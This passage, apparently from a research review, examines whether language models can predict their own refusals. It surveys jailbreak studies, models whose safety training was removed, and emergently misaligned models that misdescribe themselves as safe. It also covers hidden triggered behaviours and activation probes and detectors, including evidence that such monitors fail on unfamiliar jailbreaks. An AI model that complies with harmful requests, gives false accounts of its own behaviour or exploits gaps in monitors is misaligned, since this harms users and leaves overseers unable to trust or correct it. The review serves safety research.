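A competing task can't be the whole explanation either, because Yong and Bach used direct requests with no jailbreak. Their results better fit a third explanation, that models learn to recognise harm and to refuse it as partly separate skills, so training can weaken one and leave the other intact. Work on models' internals, including *HARC* (2026), also finds that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

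In an experiment that supports the same conclusion, Ding, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to classify 2,520 harmful prompts, but not to refuse them. Average attack success fell only from 51% to 46%, and CodeAttack's success rose from 72% to 80%. In a model that had already been through SDGO, the same training reduced attack success from 3% to 0%. The researchers think this is because SDGO had linked recognising harmful prompts with refusing them, but the improvement was about 8 prompts out of 300.

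The idea that models learn to recognise harm separately from learning to refuse explains the widest range of results, including the failures on direct requests. Competing tasks help explain why particular jailbreaks exploit this separation. The classification prompt also warns the model about harm, which probably makes the gap between recognition and refusal look larger.

Asking a model whether it would refuse could make it more cautious in the same way, which would distort its forecast of whether it will comply. Researchers could test this by asking for forecasts on the same ReNeLLM prompts, with and without harmless prompts in the same wrappers, and comparing the forecasts with the harm labels and the model's actual responses.

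## Models with altered safety training judging their own compliance

If a model's predictions track its own behaviour, they should change when that behaviour changes. GPT-4o's predictions partly changed when Binder and colleagues altered its responses, but that experiment did not involve refusals. Models with altered safety training are a harder test. They comply with requests that most assistants refuse, so a model that relied on general knowledge of AI assistants would predict refusal and nearly always be wrong.

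Only one of the studies below asks altered models to predict their responses to individual prompts. The others ask the models whether a prompt is harmful or what kind of assistant they are in general.

### Models that audit a request correctly and then comply

In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) altered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and removal of the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing. All six altered models complied with almost everything. On two collections of direct harmful requests, their responses averaged about 4.6 to 5 on a harm scale from 1 to 5. The original Qwen averaged 1.04 on one and 1.60 on the other.

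The researchers then gave the models harmful requests with an instruction not to answer them, and asked three questions:

- How far does the request violate safety policy?
- How strongly should a safe assistant refuse it?
- How much actionable harmful guidance does it ask for?

The models chose a letter that stood for a rating. The researchers calculated each score from the probabilities the model gave each letter, so a badly formatted reply couldn't affect the result.

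| Alteration | Qwen2.5 7B's scores | Llama 3.1 8B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Close to the original's | Close to the original's |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Far below the original's | Far below the original's |
| Removal of the refusal direction | Somewhat below the original's | Close to the original's |

The second question asks about a norm, although it is worded like a compliance forecast. A model can correctly say that a safe assistant should refuse a request that it is itself about to carry out. The other two questions ask for harm judgements. The reinforcement learning therefore removed nearly all of the models' refusals but left them able to say which requests an assistant should refuse. This is an extreme case of the gap between judgement and behaviour that jailbreaks expose in unmodified models, and here it appears on direct requests.

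Like the jailbreak experiments, the audit included no harmless requests, so we can't tell how much judgement the preserved scores reflect.

The collapse after supervised fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because these models got worse at almost everything. Qwen's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.3% to 9.1% and Llama's from 84.6% to 0.7%, and both became much worse at following instructions. The models may have lost their knowledge of what is harmful or no longer understood the audit question. Kabir and Tiganj didn't match the strength of the two kinds of training or repeat the training with different random seeds, so the result may not hold for supervised fine-tuning in general.

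#### A reminder to think about safety

The researchers also told the models to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. This reduced the average harm score of the models altered by reinforcement learning from 4.99 to 1.53 for Qwen and from 4.98 to 2.56 for Llama. The scores of the models altered by supervised fine-tuning fell only slightly, from 4.54 to 4.29 for Qwen and from 4.83 to 4.78 for Llama. Results were again mixed for the models whose refusal direction had been removed, with a moderate fall for Qwen and a larger one for Llama.

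If a forecast question makes a model more cautious, its predictions could differ greatly from its behavior. For example, the Qwen model altered by reinforcement learning might predict a refusal and then comply with the same request in a fresh context.

#### Asked about themselves

Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models to rate from 1 to 10 how likely they were to refuse harmful requests. The altered Qwen models generally gave very high ratings, as did the Llama models altered by reinforcement learning or by removal of the refusal direction. The fine-tuned Llama avoided giving a rating.

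The researchers also asked the models whether they were more likely than a typical safe assistant to comply with harmful requests. The two Llama models that had rated themselves highly answered yes, but so did the original Llama, which refuses most such requests, so their answers are weak evidence of self-knowledge. When asked whether training had changed their behaviour, most of the Qwen models answered no, and the altered Llama models gave unsupported accounts of harmless fine-tuning.

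These are single answers to general questions, so they are weak evidence. But they are the study's only first-person estimates of refusal, and they describe the original assistant much better than the altered one.

### Predicting a harm score before and after answering

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* comes closest to a compliance forecast. It tests six versions of Qwen2.5 32B, each fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad medical, financial, extreme sports, legal or security advice. This narrow fine-tuning made the models broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. The models answered 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social issues, and GPT-4o mini scored the harm of each response from 1 to 5.

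In the blind condition, the model reads a question and the scoring rubric and predicts what score its response will get before writing that response. In the shown condition, it sees the response it gave and predicts the score. The researchers ran each prediction ten times and took the most common answer.

In both conditions, all the models predicted too high a score when their response was harmless and too low a score when it was harmful. Seeing the response improved their predictions only modestly.

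This pattern says little about how much the models knew. On a scale from 1 to 5, a wrong prediction for a response that scored 1 must be too high, and a wrong prediction for one that scored 5 must be too low. What matters is the size of the errors. Suppose the average prediction rises by b points for each one-point rise in the actual score. Then

(average error at score 1) − (average error at score 5) = 4 × (1 − b).

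A model that always predicts 3 has errors of +2 and −2, which gives a difference of 4 and a b of 0, so its predictions contain no information. A model with errors of +0.5 and −0.5 has a b of 0.75, which would be a fairly good forecast. Both would show the pattern the researchers found. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish this pattern from regression to the mean, the tendency of noisy predictions to fall closer to the average than the true values do.

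In the shown condition, the model sees the response and has nothing left to forecast, so any remaining error comes from scoring harm differently from GPT-4o mini. The models had the same bias when they rated each other's responses. Since seeing the response helped so little, much of the error in the blind condition probably also comes from this disagreement. A better test of the forecast would compare the model's blind prediction with its own rating of the response.

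*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) tested ten models before and after removal of the refusal direction. It reports that some failed to recognise their own refusals.

### Harmful models that identify as safe

The six Qwen models differed much more when the researchers described a safe AI system and a harmful one and asked which they resembled.

| Fine-tuned on | Questions with a harmful response in at least one of ten attempts | Chose the harmful system |
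|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split. It chose the harmful system 76% to 95% of the time after the first three kinds of fine-tuning, and 1% to 14% after the others. The models trained on legal and security advice responded like the one trained on code, so the split isn't simply between code and advice. The researchers don't know which property of the training data causes the split.

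The choice between two systems also missed partial changes in how models assessed themselves. The three Qwen models that always chose the safe system rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), compared with 0.04 for the original model.

In another test, the models saw one of their own responses beside an invented alternative and had to say which they were more likely to write. One was always harmful and the other harmless, so a model could score well on one kind of response just by favouring that kind. If a model picked the harmful option equally often whether or not it was its own, its accuracy rates on its harmful and harmless responses would add up to 100%. The model trained on insecure code mostly chose the harmless option. It correctly picked 14% of its own harmful responses and 97% of its harmless ones, for a total of 111%, which is 11 points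 above that baseline. The model trained on financial advice mostly chose the harmful option and correctly picked 99% of its own harmful responses.

### Self-assessment before misalignment, after it and after realignment

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions in two rounds. The first round used insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions, and the second used secure code or correct answers to reverse the resulting misalignment.

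At each stage, the researchers measured how harmful the models were by using the worst of ten responses to each of 320 prompts. They also asked the models to rate their own harmfulness, for example by choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or giving a number. In a third test, they asked the models what they would prefer to do in hypothetical situations. The table shows averages over the three model sizes, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is more harmful.

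| Stage | Responses | Self-assessment | Stated intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | near 0 | 0.00 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Across 15 models, including the originals, self-assessments correlated with harmfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking a model about itself can give useful information about its safety, but they warn against relying on this alone. The self-assessment and harmfulness scales measure different things, so similar numbers in some rows don't mean that the self-assessments were accurate.

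After realignment, GPT-4.1 mini and nano described themselves as mostly harmless while still giving very harmful responses. Realignment reduced the harmfulness of the full GPT-4.1 trained on trivia from 0.80 to 0.18, but the averages imply that mini and nano only improved from about 0.67 to 0.56. Their self-assessments after realignment can't have averaged more than 0.21, given the overall average of 0.14.

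The trivia results may have a simpler explanation than self-awareness. A model trained on wrong answers may learn to answer short questions incorrectly. The expected answer to whether it is harmless or harmful is "harmless", so it would answer "harmful" even if it had no information about its own behaviour. This would explain why the trivia models were much more likely than the code models to state harmful intentions, and why training on correct answers repaired the self-assessments of mini and nano much more than their behaviour. It doesn't easily explain the smaller rise in the code models' self-assessments. Researchers could check this explanation by asking the trivia models neutral questions about themselves, such as whether they are language models.

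### Training a model to report what it has learned

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (July 2026) tested eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B. Seven had a hidden behaviour, such as replying in French after a special word or giving dangerous advice when a prompt mentioned the sea. The eighth was a control. When asked general questions about themselves, most of the seven gave answers that contained little or nothing about the hidden behaviour.

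The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each model:

1. They measured how the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data differed from its activity on ordinary prompts.
2. They trained the adapter to keep this difference active while the model answered general questions about itself. The questions never named the behaviour.
3. They penalised internal activity that would make the model perform the behaviour, for instance by replying in French, instead of describing it in English.

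With their adapters, the eight models correctly described their own behaviour in at least one of five attempts on an average of 66% of test questions. The average was 39% with an earlier adapter trained once on many other models. The new adapters also reduced the share of responses that confidently described the wrong behaviour from 59% to 29%, which is still high for a safety audit.

Some self-reports described behaviour beyond the training examples. The model trained to give wrong trivia answers also lied more broadly, and a separate language model judged that 420 of the trained model's 500 self-reports described this general tendency. 420 is probably too high, since independent raters accepted only about 30% of such judgements across the models they checked.

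The best evidence that the reports track behaviour comes from the French-speaking model. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved it at five points in its fine-tuning and trained a new adapter for each. They measured how much more reliably the model used French with the special word than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. While this score was 0.26 or lower, the model reported the behaviour on at most 8% of questions. Once the score reached 0.70, the model reported it on more than half. The fine-tuning data was the same throughout, so the adapters weren't just repeating that data.

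However, models with the adapters often described the right behaviour but invented the condition that triggers it. Predicting which prompts will make a model comply requires knowing that condition. The method also requires the original fine-tuning data, and the researchers tested it only on supervised fine-tuning, so it might not work on models altered by reinforcement learning.

### Which models described their new behaviour

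| Study | Altered models | Question | What the answers described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and Tiganj | Reinforcement learning or refusal direction removed | How likely are you to refuse? | The former assistant |
| *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* | Financial, medical or extreme sports advice | Which AI system do you resemble? | The new behaviour |
| *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* | Insecure code, legal or security advice | Which AI system do you resemble? | The former assistant |
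| Vaugrante and colleagues | Wrong trivia answers or insecure code | Are you harmless or harmful? | The new behaviour, less strongly after code |
| Vaugrante and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini and nano after correct trivia answers | Are you harmless or harmful? | Mostly the former assistant |
| Kutsyk and Zieliński | Hidden behaviours, no adapter | Is anything unusual about you? | Mostly the former assistant |
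| Kutsyk and Zieliński | Hidden behaviours, with an adapter | Is anything unusual about you? | Often the new behaviour |

How a model judges itself depends on how the question is asked. Training on insecure code made Qwen2.5 32B rate itself somewhat worse but never made it choose the harmful system. If Vaugrante and colleagues had offered GPT-4.1 the same choice, its results might have looked less like self-awareness.

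Training also matters, since six models fine-tuned from the same Qwen model gave different answers to the same question. One explanation is that some fine-tuning data teaches the model to play a malicious character, who would call itself malicious, while other data changes the model's behaviour without changing the character. A preliminary analysis of the Qwen models' internal activity fits this explanation, since harmful behaviour and self-assessment corresponded to almost unrelated patterns in every model.

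It's harder to say whether reinforcement learning produces less honest self-descriptions than supervised fine-tuning, because no study has asked the same model the same questions after each kind of training and got usable answers.

### A change in style or in self-knowledge

Fine-tuning might change how a model talks about itself without giving it any knowledge of its new behaviour. A model that plays a malicious character can call itself harmful because such a character would say so. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that their models may have learned to describe themselves this way.

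One experiment with the Qwen models shows that self-descriptions can change without a similar change in behaviour. The researchers trained some models to claim consciousness before training them on the bad medical, financial or sports advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but their responses were about equally harmful.

Forecasts about individual prompts could separate the two explanations. A change in style would shift the model's criterion, so that it predicts compliance more often for all requests. Knowledge of the new behaviour would raise its sensitivity (d′), because it could better tell which requests it now answers. Suppose an altered model answers 100 of 200 requests that the original refused and still refuses the other 100. If it predicts compliance for 60% of each group, its d′ is 0. If it predicts compliance for 80%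 of the requests it now answers and 20% of those it still refuses, its d′ is about 1.7. The requests it still refuses may be the most harmful ones, in which case it could score well just by judging harmfulness. An outside model should therefore forecast the altered model's responses too, as a control. This test wouldn't work on Kabir and Tiganj's models because they refuse almost nothing.

The objection about style also applies to models that wrongly claim to be safe. These models may have information about their new behaviour but still answer questions about themselves with the usual assurances of an AI assistant. The adapters got models to describe behaviours they had rarely mentioned before, which supports this possibility. But the researchers had to find the relevant internal activity and train the adapters to amplify it, so the results show that the information exists inside the model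 without showing that the model can use it when asked.

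## Classifiers that read the forecast from the model's internal activations

The experiments so far relied on models' answers. But a model may contain information about its own behaviour that its answers leave out, as Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapters suggested. With an open-weight model, a researcher can instead look for a forecast in the activations, the numbers that the model computes as it reads a prompt.

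### Training a probe on prompts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A token's activations can depend on all the tokens before it, so the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt.

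A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on these activations:

1. The researcher sends the model many prompts and records the activations of the last token in each.
2. The model answers, and a judge labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance.
3. The researcher fits a formula that predicts the label from the activations.
4. For a new prompt, the formula gives a forecast before the model has written a word.

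The simplest formula is

probability of refusal = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is a linear probe, because it only adds up weighted activations.

What a probe predicts depends on its training labels. It forecasts compliance if the labels record whether the model refused, and judges harm if they record whether the text is harmful. The linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a filtering system for chatbot traffic, judge harm. They are useful for blocking harmful exchanges but don't predict which prompts the model would have refused anyway.

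### A probe that can abstain

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes to predict several kinds of behaviour from the prompt alone. Most of their tests used activations from the 18th layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For refusals, they used WildJailbreak, a dataset of direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and benign prompts, and instructed the model to comply unless a request was malicious.

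The probe gives a forecast only when its confidence reaches a set threshold. Ashok and May ran the trained probe on a separate validation set and chose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the forecasts it kept were right. Suppose a probe is right on 85% of 1,000 validation prompts, but on 90% of the 800 where its confidence is at least 0.7. The threshold would be 0.7, and the probe would abstain on the other 200. If no threshold reaches 90%, the probe always abstains.

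The probe gave a forecast for 83% of the WildJailbreak prompts, and over 90% of those forecasts were right. When the model had to decline unanswerable questions instead of malicious ones, the probe gave a forecast for only 44% of one collection and a little over 15% of another.

The WildJailbreak result is weaker evidence of a compliance forecast than it looks, because the model had instructions to refuse malicious requests. Its refusals should therefore have followed its harm judgements unusually closely, so a probe that only detected harm could have predicted most of them. A compliance forecast would differ from a harm judgement on prompts where the model obeyed a malicious request despite its instructions. If these were 10% of the prompts, a probe could misclassify all of them and still be 90% accurate.

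In the final version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May report that the probes can identify prompts that will jailbreak the model, and that a warning system built on them reduced jailbreaking by 91%. This is better evidence that the probes detect more than whether a prompt is harmful. But the 91% has to be read alongside the share of harmless requests that the system stops, because a system that blocked every prompt would reduce jailbreaking by 100%.

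#### How far the guarantee extends

Ashok and May take their method from conformal prediction, a set of statistical techniques for limiting a classifier's errors, and describe the limit as provable. The standard theorem limits how often the true outcome is missing from the predictions across all prompts, which doesn't strictly guarantee 90% accuracy on the prompts where a probe gives a forecast.

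A more serious problem with jailbreaks is that any such guarantee assumes new prompts resemble the validation prompts. A new kind of jailbreak breaks this assumption, and the probe may then assign high confidence to a wrong forecast.

Ashok and May tested probes on unfamiliar data, but only for multiple-choice questions and for judging whether a text was positive or negative. They trained each probe on all the other datasets for the task, then used its prediction in place of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's confidence was high. This cut computation by 81% on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3%.

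The loss could be that small even if many of the probe's forecasts were wrong. All these questions had two possible answers, so whenever the probe's forecast differs from the answer the model would have given, one of them is correct. If they differ on 10 questions out of 100 and the model would have been right on 6 of those, the probe is right on the other 4, so using it lowers accuracy by only 2 points even though 10 forecasts were wrong. The test also doesn't show whether a refusal probe would work on a new kind of jailbreak.

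#### Long answers and other limits

Ashok and May report that their probes are less accurate when the model's output is longer, but the correlation was only −0.061, so length accounted for less than half a percent of the variation. Most of their tasks called for a short explanation and a one-word answer, though, so the effect could be larger for long responses. Refusals may be easier to predict because they usually come early, but a response that starts helpfully and withholds the dangerous part at the end would be harder to predict.

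The probes were close to random at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can only use what the model's activations already represent well, and a model whose activations represented its answer as wrong would presumably give another. In a comparison of Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the probes were more accurate on larger models.

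### Probes that fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to five open-weight models. They report 10,800 attempts, which is 300 more than 35 × 300, so the total probably includes the original requests without an attack. A language model judge labelled an attempt successful if the response fulfilled the harmful request, even with warnings attached.

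They then trained probes on the activations at each prompt's last token, using equal numbers of successful and failed attempts. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that can also respond to nonlinear combinations of activations.

| | Median success rate of the attacks | Success rate of the best attack | Probe accuracy on known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | at least 70% |
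| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | over 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | over 80% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% | over 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% | at least 70% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the activations contain information about which attempts will succeed. A filter built on such a probe would still raise many false alarms, because most attempts fail. For example, if 4% of attempts succeed, and the probe flags 80% of these and 20% of the failures, about one flag in seven is correct.

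For the harder test, the researchers trained the probe on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each attack had been left out once. Accuracy on the unfamiliar attack was often below chance and typically averaged less than 70%. Few probes exceeded 80%. Neural network probes also transferred poorly. The exception was Ministral 8B, a model with no explicit safety training, where all the probes transferred better.

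Some of the results below chance could be noise. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded on about 42 of 300 requests, so a balanced test of that attack could include at most about 84 prompts. On a test of that size, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points.

#### Recognising the attack instead of predicting its success

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. They acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

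The failure may have a simpler explanation. The training and test sets contained the same attack methods, and some methods work far better than others. A probe could do well by recognising the method and learning how often it works, without any information about whether the model will refuse a particular prompt.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of the 35 methods succeed on 40% of the 300 requests and the other 30 succeed on 2%. The five strong methods would produce 600 of the 780 successes but only 900 of the 9,720 failures. In a balanced test set, a rule that predicts success for the strong methods and failure for the others would be right 84% of the time, though it would have no basis for a prediction about a new method. The rule wouldn't work if the researchers had balanced successes and failures within each method, but they describe only an overall balance.

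The harm-level rule posed the same difficulty for Gondil's results. A probe also needs to beat a simple predictor based on the type of prompt, which in this case would be each attack method's average success rate.

Later work also predicts jailbreaks before the model starts to answer. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) estimates the likelihood of a jailbreak from the model's activations in a single pass, and tests the method on Llama 3.2 3B. The paper presents it as a way to detect jailbreak attempts, which is easier than predicting which attempts will succeed. On the same model, the typical attack in Kirch and colleagues' collection failed 98% of the time.

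### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A probe that predicts refusals might be detecting the model's representation of harmfulness, its tendency to refuse, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Chat software adds a few special tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The researchers compared the model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of these added tokens. The model has read the whole instruction at both positions.

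When the researchers removed the added tokens, the models refused fewer harmful requests:

| | Refused with the added tokens | Refused without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

This fall suggested to the researchers that the refusal signal forms only at the added tokens, though the unfamiliar format could have caused part of the fall.

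They tested this with the cases where harm and refusal come apart, namely harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored each of the mismatched cases:

s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless requests).

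Here h is the list of activations for the request being scored, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score means the request looks more like a refused harmful one.

At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to accept resembled those for other harmful requests, and activations for harmless requests that it went on to refuse resembled those for other harmless ones. At the last added token, the activations grouped instead by whether the model would accept or refuse the request. All three models showed both patterns on average, although in Llama 2 the second appeared only in later layers.

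This suggests that a probe should read activations at the last added token to forecast compliance, because those at the end of the instruction would mostly support a harm judgement. Both earlier studies used activations from the end of the input.

#### Steering each signal

A model may not use a pattern found in its activations, so Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing the activations while the model ran, a method called steering. They calculated a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction, subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They calculated a refusal direction from activations at the last added token, subtracting the average for accepted requests from the average for refused ones.

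Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, with each direction added at its most effective layer, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

To separate their effects, the researchers followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so it had to use a word of agreement when it recognised harm.

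| Request | Normal answer | Steering | Answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Towards harmfulness | Often changed to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Towards refusal | Mostly still "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from harmfulness | Often changed to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from refusal | Mostly still "Certainly" |

The second row is weak evidence, because a direction that favoured negative words would also leave "No" unchanged. The best evidence comes from comparing the first row with the ordinary requests. The same harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse a harmless request and, when asked whether the request was harmful, agree that it was. A direction that changes how the model judges the request would have both effects, which a direction that only favoured certain words could not easily do.

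The comparison between the two directions is less well controlled, because the researchers steered the harmfulness direction only on the tokens before the question but the refusal direction on all the tokens. They did this because steering the refusal direction on the request alone had almost no effect. They also had to word the question differently for different models, since the small models sometimes answered the original request instead.

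### Latent Guard and what jailbreaks do to the two signals

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a classifier called Latent Guard. It averages the score s across all layers at the end of the instruction and labels a request harmful if the result is positive. It needs only about 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to calculate the averages used in the score, and it uses activations that the model computes anyway.

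They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. The test used only requests that the chat model had handled wrongly. The first three rows contain jailbreaks that the chat model answered, the fourth contains harmful requests that it answered without a jailbreak, and the last contains harmless requests that it refused. Each cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy, then Llama Guard 3's.

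| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of characters from a computer search | 100.0% / 100.0% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100.0% / 97.8% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% / 0.0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Role-play and similar templates | 100.0% / 76.0% | 100.0% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
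| Harmless requests | 100.0% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. Its advantage was largest on persuasive jailbreaks, which Llama Guard 3 almost always missed.

Latent Guard misses a harmful request exactly when the request's harm score isn't positive, so the table also shows how often the harm signal remained after a successful jailbreak. It remained after nearly every successful jailbreak that used a string of characters. Persuasive rewording removed it in 25% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. In Qwen2, it was also missing for almost half of the successful template jailbreaks and almost half of the harmful requests that the model answered without a jailbreak.

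Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal in place, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, but others also make the model represent the request as harmless. The exact share of each kind depends on the zero threshold, which the researchers say may not be the best one.

#### Unfamiliar text

Latent Guard did much worse on text unlike its examples. The table below shows its results on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The last column gives the d′ that these figures imply.

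| | Safe text labelled safe | Unsafe text labelled unsafe | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.6% | 47.2% | 1.4 |
| Latent Guard, Llama 3 8B | 83.5% | 31.7% | 0.5 |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 7B | 80.1% | 34.0% | 0.4 |
| Latent Guard, Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 72.7% | 0.2 |

The Llama 2 version found the most unsafe text only because it labelled most text unsafe. In another test, on a collection of unsafe posts from OpenAI, it caught 80% to 94% of each category, while the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught 20% to 53%. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 represents different kinds of harm more similarly, which helps it generalise. But the reported results for this test include no safe posts, so the Llama 2 version could have scored well by labelling nearly everything unsafe.

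Adding a small number of examples from the same collection, such as 50 sexual posts, raised the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions to between 83% and 96%. Without safe posts, we again can't tell how many false alarms this caused.

#### A harm judgement that fails as a forecast

Latent Guard uses the model's activations to judge whether a prompt is harmful, not to predict what the model will do. The model had answered every jailbreak that Latent Guard caught in this test, so treating "harmful" as a forecast of refusal would be wrong for all of them.

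Combining the two scores would be more useful for predicting jailbreaks. A high harm score with a low refusal score would mark a prompt that the model represents as harmful but is about to answer. Zhao and colleagues plot the two scores against each other for different jailbreaks, but they don't measure how accurately the combination predicts success on new prompts. The combination would probably miss many persuasive jailbreaks, because both scores can be low for these prompts, as they are for harmless requests.

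### Scores from the first words of the answer

A method that takes less work uses logits instead of a probe. Logits are the scores a model gives every possible next token before writing one. At the end of the prompt, an observer can compare the logits of tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", with those of tokens that usually begin an answer, such as "Sure". This forecasts the first word of the response, which is often enough to show whether the model will refuse.

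*Beyond Attack Success Rate Temporal Logit Observability for LLM Safety Failures* tracks such scores as the model answers. They separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones within the first few generated tokens. Stopping the model early when the scores crossed a threshold reduced the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on benign prompts that didn't demand a particular format. Since the model has already started to answer, this is closer to detecting a jailbreak than predicting one.

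The scores also show that models can fail in different ways. Under one attack, the success rates for a Llama and a Qwen model differed by only 3.3%, but their scores changed in clearly different ways, so a probe trained on one model's failures might not work on another's.

Signals of harm can also persist after the model begins to answer. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Yinzhi Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds these signals in jailbroken models while they write a harmful response, and uses them to detect it. This is consistent with the behavior of reasoning models that write that a request is harmful and then carry it out.

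### How a model can label a prompt harmful and still answer it

Separate harm and refusal signals could explain results such as Llama 3.1 8B labelling 100% of DeepInception prompts harmful but refusing only 34%. The model's answer to the classification question reflects its harm signal, while its response to the same prompt as a request depends more directly on the refusal signal, which the jailbreak may have weakened. The role-play jailbreaks described earlier fit this explanation, since they weakened the difference between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer.

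It also fits some of the models with altered safety training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harm scores barely changed. Kabir and Tiganj's models also kept their ability to rate harmful requests after reinforcement learning, but did not keep it after supervised fine-tuning, which was much more damaging.

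However, this theory can't be used to predict which prompts will weaken the refusal signal, such as when one story suppresses it and a similar story doesn't. We can measure the signal only after the model has read the prompt. The theory also explains less about reasoning models, whose decisions can depend on the chain of thought that follows the prompt. And Zhao and colleagues studied only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, all much older and smaller than current commercial ones.

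Each signal may also be more complicated than a single direction, and harmfulness clearly is. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the directions for other categories. Steering with the direction for political campaigning changed the model's harm judgement on requests in this category 32% of the time, compared with 100% for the category's own direction.

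Refusal directions were more alike across categories, with an average similarity of 0.89 in the same comparison, but not identical. *Beyond Attack Success Rate Temporal Logit Observability for LLM Safety Failures* found that changes in the token scores matched a refusal direction in the activations for 10 of 12 combinations of model and attack. The other two suggest that one direction doesn't capture every way a model can fail to refuse. If refusal has several components, a probe trained on familiar attacks might learn only the components that matter for those attacks, which would help explain why Kirch and colleagues found such poor transfer.

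### What a probe shows about self-knowledge

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about what it will do, but not that the model can report it. The probe has learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples which activations go with refusal, whereas a model simply asked for a forecast has had no such training.

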